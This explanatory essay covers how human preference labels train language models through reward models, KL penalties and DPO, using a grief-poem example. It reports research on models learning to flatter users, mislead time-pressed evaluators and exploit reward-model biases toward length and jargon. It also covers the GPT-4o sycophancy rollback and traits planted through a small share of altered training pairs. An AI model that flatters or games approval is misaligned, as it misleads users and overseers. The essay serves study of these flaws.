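# How human labels of good and bad outputs shape what a language model learns to do well

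## From a reader's verdict to a trained model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. In preference training, a late stage in building the model, developers collect people's judgments of its outputs and adjust it until it produces outputs that people like better. Developers need these judgments because many requests have no answer key. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, and developers can train on that check alone, but no such check exists for the tone of a condolence letter or the quality of a poem.

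A *rater* is a person who judges outputs, and may be a hired contractor, an expert or an ordinary user. The rater's recorded verdict is a *label*. A label can be a score or a written comment, but most often it is a choice between two outputs for the same request. The two outputs, with the preferred one marked, form a *preference pair*.

Suppose a user asks for a short poem about grief, and the model writes two drafts. In draft A, a widower keeps buying the tea that only his wife drank. Draft B compares grief to an ocean, rhymes neatly and ends by saying that time heals. A rater reads both and picks A as the more moving. The label records only that A beat B, not why or by how much. Developers use this choice and thousands of others to change how the model writes about grief, and about many subjects that no rater saw.

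### What a checklist would train

Suppose the rater's guidelines had covered only whether a draft is a poem and whether it is eight lines long. If both drafts have eight lines, the rater has no basis for choosing between them, and the choice carries no information about grief or poetry. If B has eight lines and A has nine, the rater chooses B. After training on thousands of such pairs, the model becomes very reliable at writing eight lines.

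Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI sells human training data to AI developers, draws nearly the same contrast in a podcast interview. According to the interview notes *Edwin Chen on AI Data Quality*, he says most data companies check whether a poem has eight lines and contains the word "moon", while his own looks for surprise and imagery. Chen is describing his competitors, so his account of the industry deserves some skepticism, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.

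In *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) took 203 published poems in fixed forms such as the sonnet and the villanelle, and had 30 language models from 2025 or earlier write new poems to the same forms and themes. A model judge, meaning a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater, marked all the poems out of 5. The seven models whose scores the paper reports in detail all got between 4.91 and 4.99 on theme, so scoring theme can hardly separate one draft from another. The best score for form was 4.26. DeepSeek-R1 was the best model for overall quality, with 3.20 against 4.22 for the human poets, but it came fifth of the seven on form. A developer who rewarded form would therefore have been pushing towards a different model's habits than one who rewarded overall quality.

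The size of the quality gap is a rough estimate, because the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the tested model with the top score for form, and the seven human experts who checked its verdicts read only 58 poems. The mismatch between form and quality does not depend on the exact figures.

Checklists are still useful, because they can label preference pairs without a rater. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on these methods, gives the example of asking a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, asking again without the rule, and marking the poem that obeys the rule as the preferred one. The label costs almost nothing, and Lambert reports that pairs of this kind bring real gains in following instructions and in mathematics. They train the model to obey the rule but don't settle which poem is better. In *On “Preferences”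 and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course, Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish by two commercial models and leaves the audience to choose. He says developers turn to preferences when no right answer exists. He also calls the written instructions for raters the specification that shapes the labels, which is why the wording of the guidelines matters so much in the eight-line case.

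### Why imitation is not enough

Before people rate any of its outputs, the model goes through *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are good. The resulting *base model* has been trained on great elegies, greeting cards and school exercises, and when given the first line of a poem about grief, it continues the way such texts tend to continue.

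*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) identifies two problems with training a model only to imitate human text. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every human example, including the poor ones. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an essay on experiments with poems and tunes in 2019 and 2020, concludes that a model trained to imitate produces work of about the average quality of its corpus.

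A perfect imitator's work would be average overall, but it would occasionally write a great poem, about as often as its corpus contains one. A user can improve the odds with a prompt. The same essay describes putting a poet's name before the text so that the model continues in that poet's style, though it seemed doubtful that a prefix like "5 stars" would work for quality, which is subtler than authorship. That doubt dates from the time of GPT-2, a very small model by present standards. Later evidence is more favorable to prompting, although prompting still left most of the gap between the base model GPT-3 and a preference-trained model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters preferred the trained model's outputs 85% of the time over those of plain GPT-3, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt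 with worked examples.

Removing bad text from the training data would not obviously help. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a coding assistant in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It should know common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but it should write code like the rare good programmer in its training data. The model needs mediocre code to learn those mistakes, so it also needs some further signal to steer it toward writing good code.

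One such signal is better examples, which developers pay people to write and then train the base model to imitate. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, still comes first in most pipelines, but it needs people who can write the poem. Lambert considers it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the better one. A rater who could never have thought of the widower's tea can still feel that it is better than the ocean.

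### Why developers train a critic

The natural way to use judgments is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a draft, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring drafts become more probable. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* points out that a large model may need scores for millions of samples, more than people have the patience to provide. If a rater takes one minute to compare two short poems, judging two million poems in pairs would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

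So developers ask for a few thousand verdicts and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which drafts the raters would have preferred. Comparing 3,000 pairs of drafts at a minute each takes 50 hours. After that, the reward model can score as many drafts as training requires, using only computing time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this method to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and needed human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment.

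A few thousand ratings is only a rough estimate of how many are needed, and collecting that many doesn't guarantee a better model. The attempt described in the essay used about 7,400 ratings, but in a blind test the retrained model's samples won only 93 of 210 comparisons against the untuned model's. Poetry apparently did worse than music.

### Collecting the pairs

Developers usually start with a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. They keep a frozen copy of it, called the *reference model*. They then sample several drafts for each request. Lambert stresses that these drafts should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in their phrasing, and verdicts on another model's poems are less informative about the drafts this one will write.

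Raters then compare outputs instead of giving each one a mark out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank between four and nine outputs. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, but pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily and carry less information than the same number of separate pairs.

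When a reader compares two drafts of a poem, the preferred draft is only the better of the two. Both may be bad, but training on the pair still teaches the model which way to improve.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a request and an output and returns a single number, the reward r. To connect that number to the raters' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

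P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any reward gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If 73 of 100 readers prefer the widower poem, the gap that fits is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 90–10 split gives 2.2, and a 99–1 split gives 4.6. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

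The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves them unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues chose theirs so that the human-written summaries in their data had an average reward of 0.

Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. That is the chance that two raters make the same choice, which is different from the share of readers who prefer A, even though 72.6% looks close to 73 in 100. If 73 of 100 readers prefer A, two readers picked at random agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). For agreement of 72.6%, the typical split would have to be nearer 84 to 16, assuming that every pair of outputs divides readers in the same proportion.

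To fit the model, developers adjust it so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all preference pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the two grief poems equally, the loss on that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the preferred poem scores 1 higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Each training step shifts the two scores toward the rater's choice, with the largest shifts where the current scores have the order wrong. With 73 verdicts for A and 27 for B, the loss is smallest when A scores about 1 higher. But no pair needs a hundred readers, because the reward model learns from thousands of different pairs and can then score a poem that nobody has rated.

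To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. At that accuracy, a reward model can easily be wrong about a single pair of poems.

The formula also makes assumptions that real raters violate. It puts every output on one scale, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, it predicts that 88 of 100 raters will prefer A to C. Lambert notes that real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and that they shift with context and framing. The formula also implies that raters almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

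### Training against the reward, with a penalty

Now the language model writes drafts, and the reward model gives each whole poem one score rather than scoring each word. An algorithm then raises the probability of the drafts that scored well. For a long time, this algorithm was usually proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Left to itself, this step goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for the readers, and a language model under enough pressure finds outputs that score well for bad reasons, so that the score keeps rising while the poems get worse (*over-optimisation*). Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The quantity that the language model learns to maximise is

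r(y) − β · log[ p_new(y) / p_ref(y) ]

where y is an output, p_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it, p_new(y) is the probability under the model in training, and β (beta) is a number the developer picks. Averaged over the new model's outputs, the logarithm is a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It deters the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the model from writing things too unlike those on which the reward model learned.

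This objective has an exact solution. At the best possible trade-off, every output must have the same reward after the penalty, because otherwise the model could gain by shifting probability from one output to another. Setting the penalised rewards equal and solving for p_new gives

p_new(y) is proportional to p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Training multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For example, suppose the reference model writes only two kinds of grief poem, ocean poems 90% of the time and widower poems 10% of the time, and the reward for widower poems is higher by 1.

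| β | Factor on the odds of the widower kind | Share of widower poems after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | over 99.9% |

The labels determine r but not β. At β = 1, the factor equals the odds among the readers, 73 to 27. At β = 0.1, the same verdicts produce a model that almost never writes the ocean poem, although 27 in 100 readers preferred it.

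In practice, nobody can compute the solution directly, because the constant of proportionality is a sum over every possible text. PPO only approaches it in small steps, using sampled drafts. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that a draft's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability, plus a term that is the same for both drafts in a pair. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the shared term cancels. DPO then trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, aiming at the same optimum without a separate reward model.

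### Where the method came from

Preference training of this kind began with simulated robots and video games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, had people compare clips one or two seconds long. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a backflip. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts, with a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation. Part of the advantage came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries; with length held equal, the preference for them over the posters' summaries fell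 by about 5 percentage points. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs, with some 33,000 prompts in the ranking data, and raters preferred the resulting InstructGPT model at 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 at 175 billion. DPO followed in 2023.

### How much of the skill comes from the labels?

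InstructGPT, which was trained with human rankings, beat a model more than a hundred times its size that was trained without them. That makes the labels look decisive, but there were very few of them compared with the amount of text used in pre-training. It is hard to believe that 40 contractors taught the model English, let alone everything else its answers drew on.

The formula for the optimum has the same ambiguity, because one factor comes from the reference model and another from the reward. If raters cannot tell the widower poem from the ocean poem, the reward gap is zero and training does not change the odds between them. People who think labels set the limit of what developers can train base their argument on this. Others argue that labels only select among abilities the model already has, because a poem that the model would never have written keeps a probability of zero whatever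 its reward. Real models give almost any text some tiny probability, so this second argument depends on how tiny it is. The mathematics also does not require the verdicts to come from people, so it is compatible with a third view, that other models can supply most of them. All three views accept the mathematics but disagree about how much of the resulting skill comes from the labels.

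## First view: the labels set the limit

On the first view, preference training can only move a model toward what raters reward. Training will not add a quality that raters overlook, and it will strengthen a fault that they like. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said that training against it serves "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans" and not the real objective of solving problems. He asked, for example, how anyone would give an objective reward for telling a joke.

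In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things: what developers want, such as correct answers; what people approve when they have a few minutes to judge; and the reward model's prediction of that approval. Training directly raises only the prediction. The reward model picks up hurried readers' bias toward long or confident answers and can add errors of its own. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also identify data quality and the use of proxy rewards as the core bottleneck, and they argue that scaling up does not reliably remove it.

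Careful readers can choose the better poem in every pair and still produce labels that reward the wrong thing, so the view does not depend on raters being careless.

### What a reward model can learn from a pair

Suppose a reward model scored poems on only two features:

r = a · I + b · L

Here I is 1 if the poem has a fresh image, like the widower's tea, and 0 if it doesn't. L is the number of lines beyond eight, divided by eight, so a 16-line poem has L = 1. Training has to find the weights a and b. Real reward models combine far more features in less tidy ways, but they have the same problem.

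Since only the difference between two rewards counts, *I* cancels out if both drafts have a fresh image or neither does, and the rater's choice leaves *a* unchanged. After a thousand pairs of ocean poems, the reward model will still score the widower poem, but that score won't be based on any reader's judgment of it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express.

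Now suppose that readers care only about the image and choose the poem with an image 73% of the time, regardless of length, which again means a reward gap of 1. Suppose also that the poem with the image is eight lines longer in every pair. The verdicts then determine only the sum, a + b = 1. The correct weights, a = 1 and b = 0, fit the verdicts, but a = 0 and b = 1 fit them equally well. Training that starts with both weights at zero moves them in equal steps and ends with each at 0.5.

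| Poem | Reward if only the image counted | Reward learned from these pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean, 8 lines | 0 | 0 |
| Widower, 8 lines | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ocean, 16 lines | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ocean, 32 lines | 0 | 1.5 |

The 32-line ocean poem now gets a higher reward than the short widower poem, although no reader preferred a poem for its length. Training on this reward makes the mistake much worse. With β at 0.1, eight extra lines multiply a poem's odds by about 150.

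Pairs in which the widower poem is shorter would solve the problem. They add the equation a − b = 1, which together with a + b = 1 leaves only the correct weights. But this works only if the reward model can detect a fresh image. If it can't, and the poem with the image is longer in 80 of 100 pairs and shorter in the other 20, the longer poem wins about 64% of the time. The reward model then gives length a weight of 0.57, because length is the only thing it can detect that predicts the verdicts. This case seems more likely for poetry, since any program can count lines.

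### How closely models follow their pairs

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether preference pairs can be used to predict, before training, what new habits a model will learn from them. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and Dolci, an open preference dataset. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, they measured which features were stronger in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They then trained the model with DPO and measured which features had grown stronger in its outputs. The predictions matched the changes with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions for particular kinds of request were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, and many of those requests made up only about 0.1% of the data. The requests used to test the model also came from Dolci, so the predictions might be less accurate for requests from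 other sources.

The forecasts included some unwanted habits. Dolci contained pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after training the model was less robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Other pairs rewarded going along with users' speculative physics. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted traits by altering the examples for 5% of the prompts in supervised fine-tuning and adding new pairs for 5% of the prompts in preference training. One trait was a habit of mentioning goblins, which then appeared in half of the outputs on a standard suite of tasks. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pairs from that of the examples, but it shows that changing a small share of the training data can create a habit.

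Raters often reward quite simple features of an answer. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* finds that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in six widely studied datasets. One such concept is that an answer has several paragraphs and uses headers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) gives each trait a strength in a dataset, positive where raters favored it and negative where they didn't. Wordiness scores +0.34, +0.16 and +0.26 in the three datasets the paper compares. Politeness scores about +0.15 in two of them and almost zero in the third, so how polite a model is may depend on which raters its developers used.

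Developers can't find out what their labels reward just by asking raters what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much seven attributes of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. The raters' stated priorities matched the attributes they perceived in the answers, but revealed little about which concrete features raised their ratings. Their written comments were more informative. For example, people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

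### From a slight imbalance to a strong bias

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced five features from training pairs into reward models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as close as possible to the original. For each feature, they collected 100 such pairs, had three people judge each pair, and gave the same pairs to four reward models. The reward models preferred the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases across all five features, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness.

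All four reward models were trained on the same collection of pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had list formatting, the label favored it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer had jargon, the label favored it 54.4% of the time. The exponential in the training formula magnifies these modest imbalances. If a reward model attributes the whole imbalance to the feature, the 54.4% for jargon becomes a reward gap of 0.18, which multiplies the odds of jargon by nearly six at β = 0.1. For list formatting, the gap is 0.64 and the factor is about 600.

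Lists and jargon went wrong for different reasons. People do like lists, and their judgments about structure differed from the reward models' in only about 15% of the pairs. If lists spoil an essay, the raters' taste is at fault, and better raters would help. The jargon problem looks more like the length problem in the poem example. When people saw answers that differed mainly in jargon, they favored it much less than the reward models did. In the original pairs, jargon probably accompanied something raters did want, such as expertise. Those pairs didn't reliably separate the two, so better pairs are needed.

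### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers.

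The checks before release also relied on approval. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

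This is about as clear an example of the first view as one could expect outside a laboratory. Still, OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. The company's explanation also rests on an early assessment, not an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The testers who felt that something was off were also people, so the episode is stronger evidence against using quick reactions from the person being flattered as labels than against human judgment in general.

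### When approval rises and correctness does not

Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in tasks with known answers. They gave people three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program it wrote, and compared the results before and after preference training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. People also approved more of the wrong outputs, with the share rising from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

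Chandna, Fluri and Carroll contest this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that in the reading task the reward model was never given the text that the questions were about. The model being trained received a version cut so short that it could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of the examples. They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer base model and made some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had shown no gain. They re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute whether this experiment shows models doing so in ordinary practice.

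Their correction weakens the study as evidence about standard training, but the flawed setup still illustrates the mechanism well. A reward model that isn't given the text can't reward faithfulness to it, so it rewards arguments that merely sound faithful. In the reading task, the researchers could fix this by supplying the missing pages. Nobody knows of an equivalent fix for a reward model that can't distinguish a fresh image from a stale one.

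### How far correction has worked

The best objection to the first view is that developers can find these biases and remove them, so a flaw in the labels need not become a flaw in the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to show it, and trained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer. For the grief poems, this would mean adding pairs in which a short widower poem is preferred to a padded ocean poem. Disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and the reward models did about as well as before on a general benchmark. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

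Even before the correction, the reward models favored flattery less often than people did, so reducing that preference further moved them away from the human majority. Judged by agreement with that majority, a reward model that favors flattery less counts as worse. If developers want less flattery than their raters do, they have to decide that the raters are wrong, and more labels from the same raters won't settle that question.

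Corrections can also overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the strongest available. An older model still favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, now have the opposite bias, and on school mathematics problems they sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Other biases remain. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred responses that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions where they picked the right answer without the suggestion.

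Fein and colleagues also tried correcting reward models without retraining them. They took the average difference in a model's internal activity between, for example, long and short versions of the same answer, and removed that component before the model computed its reward. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. With all three corrections in place, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed on flattery because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other harm. They also found that rewards vary slightly with how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models, and they class this bias as similarly resistant to correction.

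Bhalla and colleagues, who corrected the training of the language model itself, got similar results. They could bring bold type, tables and emoji most of the way back to their earlier rates with little loss of ability, although suppressing one kind of formatting often suppressed the others too. They also targeted four habits tied to particular kinds of request, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links on sensitive topics. The best correction had a statistically reliable effect only on the links. Correction barely changed general flattery, which had been high before the model saw any preference pairs. This is also a problem for the first view, since the pairs can't have caused a habit the model already had.

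So correction works best on features that a developer can name and that have little to do with an answer's quality. It helps much less with a feature that improves some answers and makes others worse.

### What this view predicts for poetry

If this view is right, a model's poems will take on the features that distinguish preferred drafts from rejected ones. Raters who skim may favor neat rhymes and a consoling last line, and the model will then write more of both, even in poems that would be better without them. If every labeled draft comes from a model that writes only ocean poems, more labels will improve the ocean poems but won't make it possible to reliably score the poem about the widower's tea.

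Developers should be able to correct excess length, forced rhyme and stock phrases, because they can describe these faults and build a detector for them. Bhalla and colleagues could even strengthen a poetic tone by adding a term to the reward, but the ocean poem already has one. Consolation would be harder to correct, because a consoling ending suits some poems about grief. A penalty on consolation would penalize those poems along with the glib ones, much as the fix for flattery reduced agreement with users who were right.

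The view also predicts that, if attentive readers can recognise a good poem, replacing hurried raters with attentive ones would improve the poems more than enlarging the model would. The view would be less plausible if a model trained on mediocre judgments wrote better poems than its raters could reliably pick out. Experiments with weak supervisors and strong models test this possibility outside poetry.

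## Second view: labels select among abilities the model already has

The second view is that a model acquires its skills in pre-training, and labels only change how often it uses each one. If so, raters could get better poems from a model than they could write themselves, as long as the model already writes such poems occasionally.

This view is plausible because the labels contain so little information. InstructGPT's raters ranked at most nine outputs at once. Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, and the rankings for all of the roughly 33,000 prompts carry at most 76 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of about 13,000 words. That may be enough to show a model which of its existing ways of answering people like, but it is hardly enough to teach the model to write.

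The training formula gives a similar result. With β at 0.1, training can raise the odds of the better kind of poem about 22,000-fold. If the reference model writes a widower poem once in 1,000 drafts, training can raise the share to about 96%. If it writes such a poem once in a billion drafts, the same training raises the rate to only about one in 45,000.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a growing consensus that training after pre-training mostly reinforces existing abilities, but adds that the mechanism is still actively debated.

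### A thousand examples

The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for this later training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 requests with good answers, without any preference training.

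Raters then compared the model's answers to 300 new requests with those of commercial systems. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and at least as good as DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, was built on a different base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty conversations seem far too few to teach a model how to converse, so it had probably learned most of that skill from pre-training text.

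Zhou and colleagues also found that using 16 times as many examples did not improve a smaller model's answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality did improve them, by half a point on a six-point scale. But the filter relied partly on human judgment. From the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the researchers kept only top answers with a voter score of at least 10. The experiment therefore shows that a model can manage with few examples, but not that it can manage with few human judgments.

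Later work has treated the hypothesis as too vague to settle. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such experiments show how far superficial methods can go but do not measure how much of the change is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters of the hypothesis have relied on three separate findings: developers can adapt a model with few examples, by changing few of its parameters, or with a well-written prompt alone. None implies the others, and critics have exploited the lack of definitions for terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". The paper proposes a more precise definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs the task.

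In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and used a sparse autoencoder to track how its internal features changed. Most of the features that grew stronger concerned layout and notation, such as breaks between steps, while features tied to the content of the problem grew weaker.

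The researchers then added the strengthened features to the original model's activity without training it. Its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. This score counted an answer only if it was correct and in the required format. When the researchers ignored the format, accuracy changed much less. So most of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format, much as the hypothesis predicts. However, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when format was ignored, so style and format can't explain all of the improvement.

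### How a model can outdo its raters

Suppose a rater picks the poem with the fresh image in 70 of 100 pairs and makes mistakes at random in the other 30. A model that can recognize a fresh image fits these labels best by always choosing the poem that has one, which makes it correct in all 100 pairs even though it agrees with the rater in only 70.

Now suppose all 30 mistakes occur in pairs where the other poem rhymes neatly. The rule "choose the image, unless the other poem rhymes neatly" fits every label, and with enough labels the model will learn it. The model is then right only 70% of the time, like the rater. Training can average out scattered mistakes, but the model tends to copy mistakes that follow a pattern.

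Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, tested how this works in practice in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a small model in place of a fallible human. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger base model, the student, on those faulty labels. To find out what the large model could do at its best, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

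performance gap recovered = (student − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

For example, suppose the small model picks the better of two poems 60% of the time, and the large model trained on correct labels does so 80% of the time. If the student gets 70%, it has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half of the gap. If it copies all of the small model's mistakes, it gets 60% and recovers nothing. The measure is a fraction, so recovering half of a two-point gap counts as much as recovering half of a 20-point gap.

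| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | With additional methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervision, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% at best when the models were close in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels on |
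| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 30–40%, but only by using correct labels to decide when to stop training |

The students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, which is the best experimental support for the second view. On the benchmarks, the most effective addition was a term in the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

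Burns and colleagues also found that training on faulty labels can make a model's correct knowledge easier to extract. On a set of benchmarks, a simple classifier that read the large model's internal activity was right 72% of the time. After the model had trained on the faulty labels, a new classifier of the same kind was right 78% of the time. A model fully trained on correct labels was right 82% of the time. Both classifiers learned from correct labels, so the improvement came from a change in the model's internal activity.

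The last row of the table matters most for poetry, and it counts against the second view. The correct labels in that task were people's own preferences, and a small model's guesses about those preferences were a poor substitute for them. If a large model already contained the raters' standard and needed only a hint, it should have recovered more. Burns and colleagues do not explain why the tasks differ. One possible reason is that a benchmark question usually has an answer that pre-training makes obvious, while raters' preferences depend partly on the guidelines they follow.

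The better results may also be too optimistic. The large models' pre-training data probably included questions like those in the benchmarks, along with good answers. It included much less text that imitates a small model's mistakes. Human raters' mistakes may be easier to copy, because pre-training text is full of human opinions. For example, a model trained on a lot of praise for consoling poems could easily learn that its raters like consolation.

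A theoretical follow-up, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and that its confidence must match how often it is right. It also warns against training the student for too long. Burns and colleagues had found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

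### Doing without human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) removes the supervisor. In a version of its method designed for large datasets, the model first labels a set of questions itself, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions between the labels. The algorithm then divides the data into parts, trains the model on all but one part, and has the model relabel the remaining part. Repeating this makes each label easier to predict from the others. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several others that use only unlabeled questions have matched fine-tuning on correct labels.

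If that holds widely, labels can't be the source of the skill, because these methods use none for the task. But labels that agree with one another can still be wrong. For example, they might always favor poems with a consoling last line. For a task like poetry, someone would still have to decide whether the standard that emerges is the one they want.

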